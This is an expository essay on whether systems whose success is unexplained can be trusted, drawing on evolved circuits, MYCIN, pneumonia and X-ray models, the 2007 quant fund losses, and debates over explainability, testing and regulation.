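The two researchers looked for hidden activity in three ways and found none. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change, fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to outside pins, one at a time. Some of this probing stopped the circuit from working, but they were able to check at least one signal from every loop while it worked. Finally, they used two spare cells to build a detector for bursts of activity too brief to see from outside.

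A simulation of the circuit also stopped changing within a few tens of nanoseconds, but it never distinguished the pulses, no matter how much Thompson and Layzell varied the delays and stray capacitances. They then built a copy from separate small chips with similar relative delays, but it failed too. The effect therefore depended on some property of the original chip that neither the simulation nor the copy reproduced.

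They found another clue in the first circuit of the evolutionary run to respond to pulse length. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in small details, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

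The final circuit contained similar oscillations. When a pulse ended, the main loops restarted, and their first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depended on the length of the pulse. The remaining gates turned this small difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well enough to simulate it. The stage depended on the exact signal delays between the two groups of gates, and the unconnected cells all lay on or next to the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip, so these cells apparently fine-tuned the timing.

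Thompson and Layzell never identified what made the loops start differently after pulses of different lengths. They ruled out several causes, including circulating signals and heat produced by the circuit itself. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell's explanation was incomplete, but it helped them judge whether the circuit would keep working over time. A circuit with feedback loops can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour because of its own internal dynamics. Each fitness test lasted only five seconds, so the genetic algorithm could not have weeded out a circuit with this fault. But in the tone detector, every high half of the incoming wave forces the gates back into a stable state, 1,000 times a second for the slow tone and 10,000 times for the fast one. A disturbance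 therefore has very little time to build up, and Thompson and Layzell thought the circuit was very unlikely to malfunction in the long term.

This argument is good for the gates but weaker for the unidentified effect. That effect preserves information about how long the pulse lasted, so the reset evidently does not erase it. The argument also does not cover ageing, temperature changes or a move to another chip.

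### An oscillator that was really a radio

In 2002, Layzell and Jon Bird described a case that was easier to explain. They had tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself, on a board of transistors and programmable switches. Some circuits scored well without generating any wave of their own. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks acting as an aerial.

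The mechanism was unknown at first, as with the tone detector, but Bird and Layzell identified the source of the signal. Their explanation also exposed a fault in the fitness function, which had measured the wave at the output but not its source. A high-scoring circuit could therefore be useless in a room without the right computer.

### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

Anyone could read MYCIN's if-then rules, and the program could show which ones it had used. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the user asks how MYCIN established that an infection was bacterial, and the program lists seven rules with the strength of the evidence from each. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type "WHY" to see the immediate reason for it, and "WHY" again to see the larger goal behind it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue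 that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

William Clancey discovered how little these answers explained when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason, so it could apply the rule but not justify it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that as a newcomer to the project in 1975 he understood every word of the rule but couldn't see why it was correct.

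This rule is unjustified in the mildest sense, because doctors knew the reason but nobody had written it down. Other reasons were implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but that assumption appeared nowhere in the program.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. When several rules could help with the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. This often determined which question came first, so a student who copied MYCIN's order of questions would have learned a partly arbitrary sequence.

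When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or could only do so slowly and tentatively. A familiar explanation could also be wrong. Medical students learned that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" the sugar. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a useful sign.

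Questioning experts patiently could recover many of the reasons. One of MYCIN's more daunting rules was a table that linked five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to four types of meningitis, with a certainty factor for most combinations. An expert summarised it by saying he thought of a virus when the protein was below 40, and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis when it was above 100. This reflected the general principle that an infection of the membranes stimulates protein production.

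Clancey also wrote a program that could explain MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, reaches the site of the disease, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, it explained that alcoholism is a risk factor because organisms from an alcoholic's mouth can get into the lungs and the patient has less resistance to infection. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a more ambitious redesign of MYCIN's knowledge for teaching, which took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the original rules.

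The criticism does not apply equally to every rule. Rule 280 in the sample consultation comes with a note justifying it on the grounds that some ethnic groups are more susceptible to a certain fungal meningitis, with a reference to a medical journal. A user could read this note, but MYCIN could not use it to work out when the rule should not apply.

Knowing the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent blackened teeth may break it when the infection could kill the child. Clancey also mentions an outbreak of the same fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, the usual place to catch it. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but a program with a rule based only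 on where the patient has travelled will reach the wrong conclusion.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules could try to recall their reasons, but when a model learns a rule from data, there is no author to ask. In 2015, Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and colleagues described a 1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home.

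One of the models learned if-then rules from the records, including a rule that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them.

Suppose intensive care lowered the death rate among asthma patients to 5%, from the 15% expected with ordinary care, while 10% of other patients died. A model trained on these patients' records would predict a lower risk for those with asthma, and it would be accurate as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. If a hospital used its predictions to send asthma patients home, their death rate could rise to 15% or more.

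The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had probably learned the same asthma pattern from the same records, and it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. The asthma rule came without a justification, but doctors could explain it once somebody had read it. Nobody could read the neural network to look for similar mistakes.

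Caruana and colleagues recommended a kind of model that is easier to inspect. It calculates risk by adding up separate contributions:

score = base + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The model may also include some contributions from pairs of facts. Each contribution is a curve or chart that a doctor can look at. If the contribution from asthma is clearly wrong, the doctor can change it without changing the rest of the model. Leaving asthma out of the training data is less safe, because the model may infer it from other facts in the record, such as breathing difficulties. Somebody still has to recognise the mistake, which is easy for asthma but may be hard for a laboratory test with an unfamiliar effect.

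### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

A network for reading X-rays works from thousands of points of brightness, so researchers cannot turn it into a short list of charts, but they can test what information it picks up. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the National Institutes of Health. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital instead of the disease, it was right almost every time. One possible clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which can differ between hospitals.

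Recognising the hospital can produce a good score without any medical knowledge. Suppose researchers mix 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 340 patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from another where only 10 do. A program gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score. If we pair each sick patient with each healthy one, the program ranks 58% of the pairs correctly and 1% wrongly, and the other 41% are ties. The area under the curve counts each tie as half:

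0.58 + 0.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.79.

This figure alone does not show that the program had learned something about lungs. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia networks on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied any training data. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on these than on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the data.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers made the same mistake by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined networks trained on such data and found that their accuracy fell sharply at new hospitals. To see what the networks had learned, they used image-generating programs to alter X-rays so that a network would change its answer. Some of these changes were to text markers and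 the edges of the image, which have nothing to do with the virus.

Both investigations found faults in unreadable procedures without explaining how the whole procedure worked. Finding a fault is often enough for a practical decision, because a hospital can, without understanding every weight, reject a network that responds to text in the corner of an image. But a test for one shortcut can't show that a network uses no others.

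More recently, researchers have tried to remove shortcuts as well as find them. In 2025, Frederik Pahde and colleagues described a partly automated method, which they tested on four medical datasets that included images and electrical recordings of the heart. Suppose many photographs of harmless moles also show a sticking plaster, and a network has learned to treat a plaster as a sign that the mole is harmless. The network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. By comparing the lists for photographs with and without plasters, researchers can find the combination of numbers that changes when a plaster is present. They can use that combination to find more photographs with plasters, which leaves fewer to label by hand. They can then retrain or adjust the network to depend less on it.

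Pahde and colleagues reported that their corrections made several types of network more robust. But a person still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts, and some shortcuts look like medical evidence. For example, a tube inserted to treat a collapsed lung shows up on an X-ray and reveals the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube may score well on old images but miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need the diagnosis.

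### Reconstructing the losses of August 2007

The losses two months after Kelly's article on computer-driven investing came mostly from funds that picked stocks by formula. These funds bought some shares and sold others short in roughly equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the market was not supposed to affect them much. In the first half of August 2007, several of the most successful reported losses of 5% to 30%. Renaissance told its investors that a key fund had lost 8.7% in the first days of the month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

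The funds kept their programs secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) tested a simple formula as a stand-in. Each day, the formula buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to how far each stock was from the average. For example, if four stocks moved by +3%, +1%, -1% and -3%, it would sell short $75 of the first and $25 of the second, and buy $25 of the third and $75 of the fourth.

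The formula is easy to read, and economists can plausibly explain why it should make money. It buys shares that others are rushing to sell, and the price often recovers afterwards. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they may when a large fund has to sell its holdings quickly. Khandani and Lo could therefore use the formula's losses as a sign of forced selling.

| Date | Return of the simple formula | Return of the S&P 500 |
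|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2007 | 0.50% | 2.42% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | 0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | 1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | 5.92% | 0.04% |

The formula lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, or 7.6 standard deviations if we go by its volatility in 2006. A fund that had borrowed heavily would have lost much more. Investors normally needed $100 million of capital to buy $100 million of shares and sell another $100 million short, but some could do it with $25 million. Their loss would have been four times as large:

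4 × 6.85% = 27.4%,

which is close to the worst losses that funds reported.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losing money on mortgages. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and its purchases to close its short positions pushed up the prices of shares it had bet against. Other funds used similar formulas and held similar positions, so they lost money too. Some reduced their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same direction.

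The rebound on 10 August supports this account. If the formulas had permanently stopped working, it would not be obvious why prices returned so quickly towards their earlier levels. Over the whole week, the simple formula lost only 0.43%. Funds that had cut their positions during the fall missed part of the recovery.

Growing competition may have made such a chain reaction more likely. Before trading costs, the formula's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have needed nearly four times as much leverage. Khandani and Lo also ran the formula on data from August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into serious trouble. They found little or no effect on the formula's profits. They suggest this was because fewer funds then traded both bonds and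 shares, less money followed such formulas, and funds may have borrowed less.

In a follow-up that reused the title *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) looked at individual trades and dated the selling more precisely. Their simulations pointed to a burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also concluded that traders who normally buy when others rush to sell had withdrawn from the market starting on 8 August, which would have made the losses worse. They found signs that the trouble had begun in July and continued until the end of the year.

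This explanation of the losses is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it from the funds' own records. In the first paper, Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and warn that they could be far off the mark. Lo was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm, so he knew the business but had a stake in it. The paper does not show why any particular fund's program had worked before August. The simple formula came with a reason for its profits, but nobody could tell from its past returns how many other investors held the same shares and might have to sell them on the same day.

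### Full explanations, limits on failure and faults

The table compares what each group of researchers achieved.

| System | What nobody could explain at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | Unknown mechanism | A partial explanation, and good grounds for expecting no long-term malfunction |
| Evolved "oscillator" | Unknown mechanism | A full explanation, which was also a fault |
| MYCIN | Unjustified rules | Medical reasons for many rules |
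| Pneumonia models | An unjustified rule and an unreadable network | An explanation of the rule, and a likely fault in the network |
| X-ray networks | Unreadable procedures | Faults, but no full explanation |
| Stock-picking funds | Sudden losses by secret programs | A plausible explanation of the losses, but not of earlier profits |

Effort does not explain the differences. Thompson and Layzell worked much harder on the tone detector than doctors had to on the asthma rule, but they had nobody to ask about it and never found the physical cause. The doctors already knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma, so they recognised the reason for the rule as soon as they saw it. Clancey also depended on people who knew the medicine.

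Researchers often found it easier to show that a system had a fault than to explain why it worked. To find a fault, Zech and colleagues needed only X-rays from other hospitals and a test of whether a network could tell the hospitals apart. To explain why a network succeeds on a particular X-ray, they would have had to separate the signs of disease from every other pattern that might have contributed to its answer.

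Only Thompson and Layzell gave grounds for ruling out a whole class of future failures. Their grounds were that the gates return to a stable state during every pulse, whatever happened before it. Nobody has found a comparable property in the X-ray networks that would rule out other shortcuts. Future failures are even harder to rule out for stock-picking funds, because their results depend partly on what other investors own.

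## Whether unexplained success can be trusted

Hospitals and funds usually have to decide whether to use a system before anyone has explained it, and for some systems an explanation may never come. The argument for using them anyway is short:

1. Tests have shown that the system is reliable.
2. Reliability is what its users need.
3. So they can use it without an explanation.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended this position for medicine by comparing programs with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks that people who demand explanations have something like structural engineering in mind. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors often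 lack that knowledge, so a careful trial is usually better evidence than a theory.

Treatments based on theory have also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but they stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because the people who took it developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate.

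London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Suppose an unreadable program finds 900 of 1,000 cancers and a readable one finds 850. A hospital that insists on the readable one misses 50 more cancers. The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reply that a less accurate program can still be better for patients if doctors make better use of it. If doctors act on 70% of the unreadable program's correct warnings and 80% of the readable one's, they treat 630 patients using the first and 680 using the second. Both arguments therefore depend on how doctors use each program, which can't be learned by testing the program alone.

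Past success is better evidence for a drug than for a program, because every aspirin tablet contains the same compound and human bodies change slowly, while a program's inputs change whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or treats its patients differently. Even a long record can miss a serious harm. Doctors had given aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness.

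London asks for much more than a good score. He wants developers to test each program on data from several places, compare it with ordinary care in trials, state which tasks it is for (as a drug's label does), and keep checking it afterwards. Few of the diagnostic programs that have beaten doctors on past cases meet this standard, so the first premise is still unproven for most of them.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

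Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the first premise into a theory of when doctors may believe a program. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses gives trustworthy results most of the time, staff are justified in believing its next result, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that a program is reliable:

- Developers have compared its answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
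- They have checked that the results don't depend on some poor simplification in the model.
- The methods used to build and run it have a known record of success and failure.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program can solve the problem by explaining the first. Doctors would need a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly, and the second may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent, because they introduce reliability as a ground for trust that doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient.

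A program that is right "most of the time" at one hospital may be right less often at another, because the patients differ. Suppose a program is right for 98% of patients with ordinary symptoms and 68% of patients with unusual ones. In a test with 900 ordinary patients and 100 unusual ones, it gets 882 + 68 = 950 right, or 95%. At a specialist hospital where half of the patients are unusual, it is right only 83% of the time. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies in this way. They mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

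Believing a result doesn't settle how to act on it. Suppose a program correctly reports that each of 100 premature babies has a 20% risk of a dangerous infection. If doctors give all of them antibiotics, about 80 babies risk side effects from drugs they didn't need. If the doctors wait for symptoms, about 20 babies get treatment late. Two doctors who believe the program and put safety first can still choose differently, and an explanation of the program would not settle their disagreement.

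### Experts who cannot explain themselves either

People already rely on experts who can't say how they reach their conclusions. Polanyi (1962), a chemist who became a philosopher, argues in *Tacit Knowing* that there are things "we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep one's balance on a bicycle or recognise a face. The British police had a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, and even then the picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi thought that diagnosis works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but students have to learn to recognise it at the bedside, and much of what they learn there isn't in any book.

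Experts who do give reasons may be wrong about them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

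Nisbett and Wilson also discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to each fact about a patient or a share. Researchers compared these stated weights with those in a formula fitted to each person's judgements. The two sets differed seriously, though they nearly always agreed to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the professionals were remembering rules from their training rather than observing their own thinking. There is less evidence on experts than the paper's fame suggests. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the paper perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness, but add that no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

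Doctors' own reasons may be made up, so it would be unfair to reject a program just because it can't give any. But that doesn't mean the program is as safe as the doctors. If a doctor misses 5% of cases, a colleague with different habits may catch some of them, while a second copy of a program will miss the same cases as the first. A fault in widely used software can also affect every hospital that uses it at once.

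### What a good test result leaves open

The opposing argument also starts from the tests:

1. A test measures reliability under particular conditions.
2. Without knowing why a system works, nobody can tell which changes will break it.
3. So success in a test justifies less trust than it seems to.

The X-ray networks that did worse at new hospitals showed that the first premise is true. The second is too strong. Thompson found his tone detector's temperature limits by testing it, years before he and Layzell analysed how it worked. Testing can reveal which changes break a system, but only among the changes somebody thinks to try.

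An explanation helps people predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried or that nobody should try. Knowing the reason behind the asthma rule, for example, let doctors predict the danger of sending pneumonia patients with asthma home without trying it. London replies that the model's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He is right, but somebody still had to notice that this was a different question, and the readable rule made that much easier.

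The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a good test result deserves nearly full trust when the conditions of use closely match those of the test and people notice mistakes quickly. It deserves much less trust when conditions keep changing or mistakes go unnoticed for years.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by building a readable model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do this for important decisions, because explaining an unreadable model afterwards perpetuates bad practice and could cause great harm. Rudin also argues that readable models are often about as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure, and Dawes's simple formulas fit this claim.

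The case for readable models is much stronger for a table of test results than for an image such as a mammogram. A doctor can inspect a chart of how risk rises with age, but a chart of how it rises with the brightness of one point in an X-ray would be meaningless. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields in which readable models could replace unreadable ones, and researchers have built networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of earlier ones. A person can look at the matching parts but may still not see why the network treats them as similar.

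For unreadable networks, developers often add a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. One way to make a heatmap is to cover small patches of the image one at a time, running the network again for each. If covering a patch lowers the score for pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.4, that patch gets a strong colour, while a patch that leaves the score at 0.9 stays pale.

The map shows which part of the image influenced the network, but not which feature in that part. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how clinicians fill this gap with their own medical knowledge and tend to assume that the network used the features they would have used. If the coloured patch contains both fluid and a tube, for example, a doctor may assume that the network responded to the fluid when it actually responded to the tube. According to *Explainability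 and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heatmaps often highlight surgical staples, skin markings or pen marks. Such a map helps a developer see that the network is using a shortcut, but a map that happens to look medically sensible is more dangerous because a shortcut can go unnoticed.

Explanations can also be unstable. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a small change in the input can change the explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* quotes Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. The paper itself argues that an approximation can still help doctors understand a program and work with it more accurately.

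Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are more sceptical in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They describe failures that could mislead doctors about individual patients, and warn against making explanations a requirement for clinical use. They recommend rigorous testing instead, on new patients from the original hospitals and on patients from elsewhere.

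Researchers can test whether explanations help doctors catch a wrong answer. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with a program's diagnosis, with or without a heatmap to explain it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the diagnoses, and in those cases the heatmap highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. Without the program, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the program changed this figure, in percentage points.

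| Program's diagnoses | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased program did much more harm than the ordinary one did good. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment used written cases and only one style of explanation, so a clearer style might work better. But it is direct evidence that doctors can look at an explanation of a bad diagnosis and still accept the diagnosis.

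### What can take the place of an explanation

Engineers can formally prove that a digital circuit's logic is correct. They can't do this for an antenna, but they can measure its signal in every direction that matters. Neither method requires knowing why the design has a strange shape.

Diagnosis has no equivalent of a proof, so hospitals have to rely on trials and then on monitoring, which can be slow. Suppose a screening program used to find 90% of cancers and now finds only 80%. With 36 cancers, luck typically moves the measured rate by

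√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 36) = 5 percentage points,

so the drop is twice that size, and the hospital has roughly an even chance of noticing it by the usual standard. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, this takes 6,000 screenings. The hospital also has to learn which cancers the program missed, and some of those may not appear until two years later. A serious fault could therefore affect thousands of women before anyone had good evidence of it.

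Monitoring is even less effective for a fund, because it may take decades of results to distinguish skill from luck. A reason for expecting a rule to work therefore matters more here than in the other two cases. The economist Gary Smith illustrates this in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*. His computer tried every pair among 100 variables to predict the next day's level of the S&P 500 in 2016, and the best pair's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real values. Smith asks the reader to suppose that the two variables were the daily high temperature in Curtin, Australia, and the daily low in Antelope, Montana. A person would reject this rule at once, but nothing in the program would rule it out.

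A calculation shows how much a good reason could add. Suppose a test passes 80% of the rules that really work and 2.5% of those that don't. If only 1% of the rules that a blind search turns up really work, then 0.8% of all the rules are good and pass, and about 2.5% are worthless and pass. Only 24% of the rules that pass are good. If 20% of the rules with a sound economic reason work, 89% of those that pass are good. (This benefit disappears if somebody invents the reason after seeing the result, which is easy to do.)

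When neither a strategy's record nor the reason it should work is convincing, a fund can limit its losses by borrowing less, putting only a small part of its money into the strategy, and stopping trading after a fixed loss. These limits do not make the strategy more likely to work, and they can fail when they are most needed. A fund that decides to sell at a 10% loss may find no buyers at that price if other funds are selling the same shares.

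### What the rules require

Medical regulators mostly ask for evidence of performance. In the United States, the maker of a diagnostic program generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The maker does not have to explain how a neural network reaches each result. But under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

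In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a clinical evaluation checked by an independent body, and its maker must keep monitoring it after sale. The AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret their output and oversee them, but it does not require a model whose inner workings people can understand.

Rules for trading programs concentrate on limiting damage. American brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. European firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Neither rule requires firms to explain why a strategy should make money. American bank regulators came closer to requiring an explanation in 2011, when they issued guidance telling banks to check that a model's design was sound as well as to compare its forecasts with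 what happened.

### From single tasks to machines in general

These examples are weak evidence that machines are overtaking people in general, although writers sometimes use them to argue this. In people, expertise in one field is a fairly good sign of wider ability. Somebody who can diagnose meningitis can almost certainly also read a newspaper and plan a journey, because people learn medicine with abilities that they use for many other things. A narrow system does not need those abilities. The Leeds program combined probabilities for seven causes of abdominal pain, and nothing in that calculation would help it diagnose a broken wrist.

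Ten programs that each beat experts at one task do not add up to a machine that can do all ten, because something still has to recognise which task a situation calls for. Lists of such successes are also biased. The successes mostly come from tasks with fixed inputs and a clear score, which suit machines, and writers who compile the lists have little reason to include failures.

But success at a single task does disprove the claim that the task requires general intelligence, and sceptics have often had to abandon such claims. In his 2019 paper, Smith argued that computers lack common sense, and cited a test in which they have to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The axe can't cut down the tree because it is too small", for example, "it" is the axe, but if "small" is changed to "thick", "it" is the tree. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, when guessing would have scored 44%.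 By 2019, language models trained on similar sentences were scoring above 90%. Smith was right that skill at chess is no evidence of common sense, but the test he cited was a poor guide to what other programs could soon do.

To show that a system has broad ability, researchers have to test it on many different tasks. OpenAI's o1 offers some evidence of broad ability, since it diagnosed written cases well without being built for medicine. But even general-purpose systems can be much better at some tasks than others. Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, for example, handled written medical questions well but was clearly worse than primary care doctors at examining patients over video.
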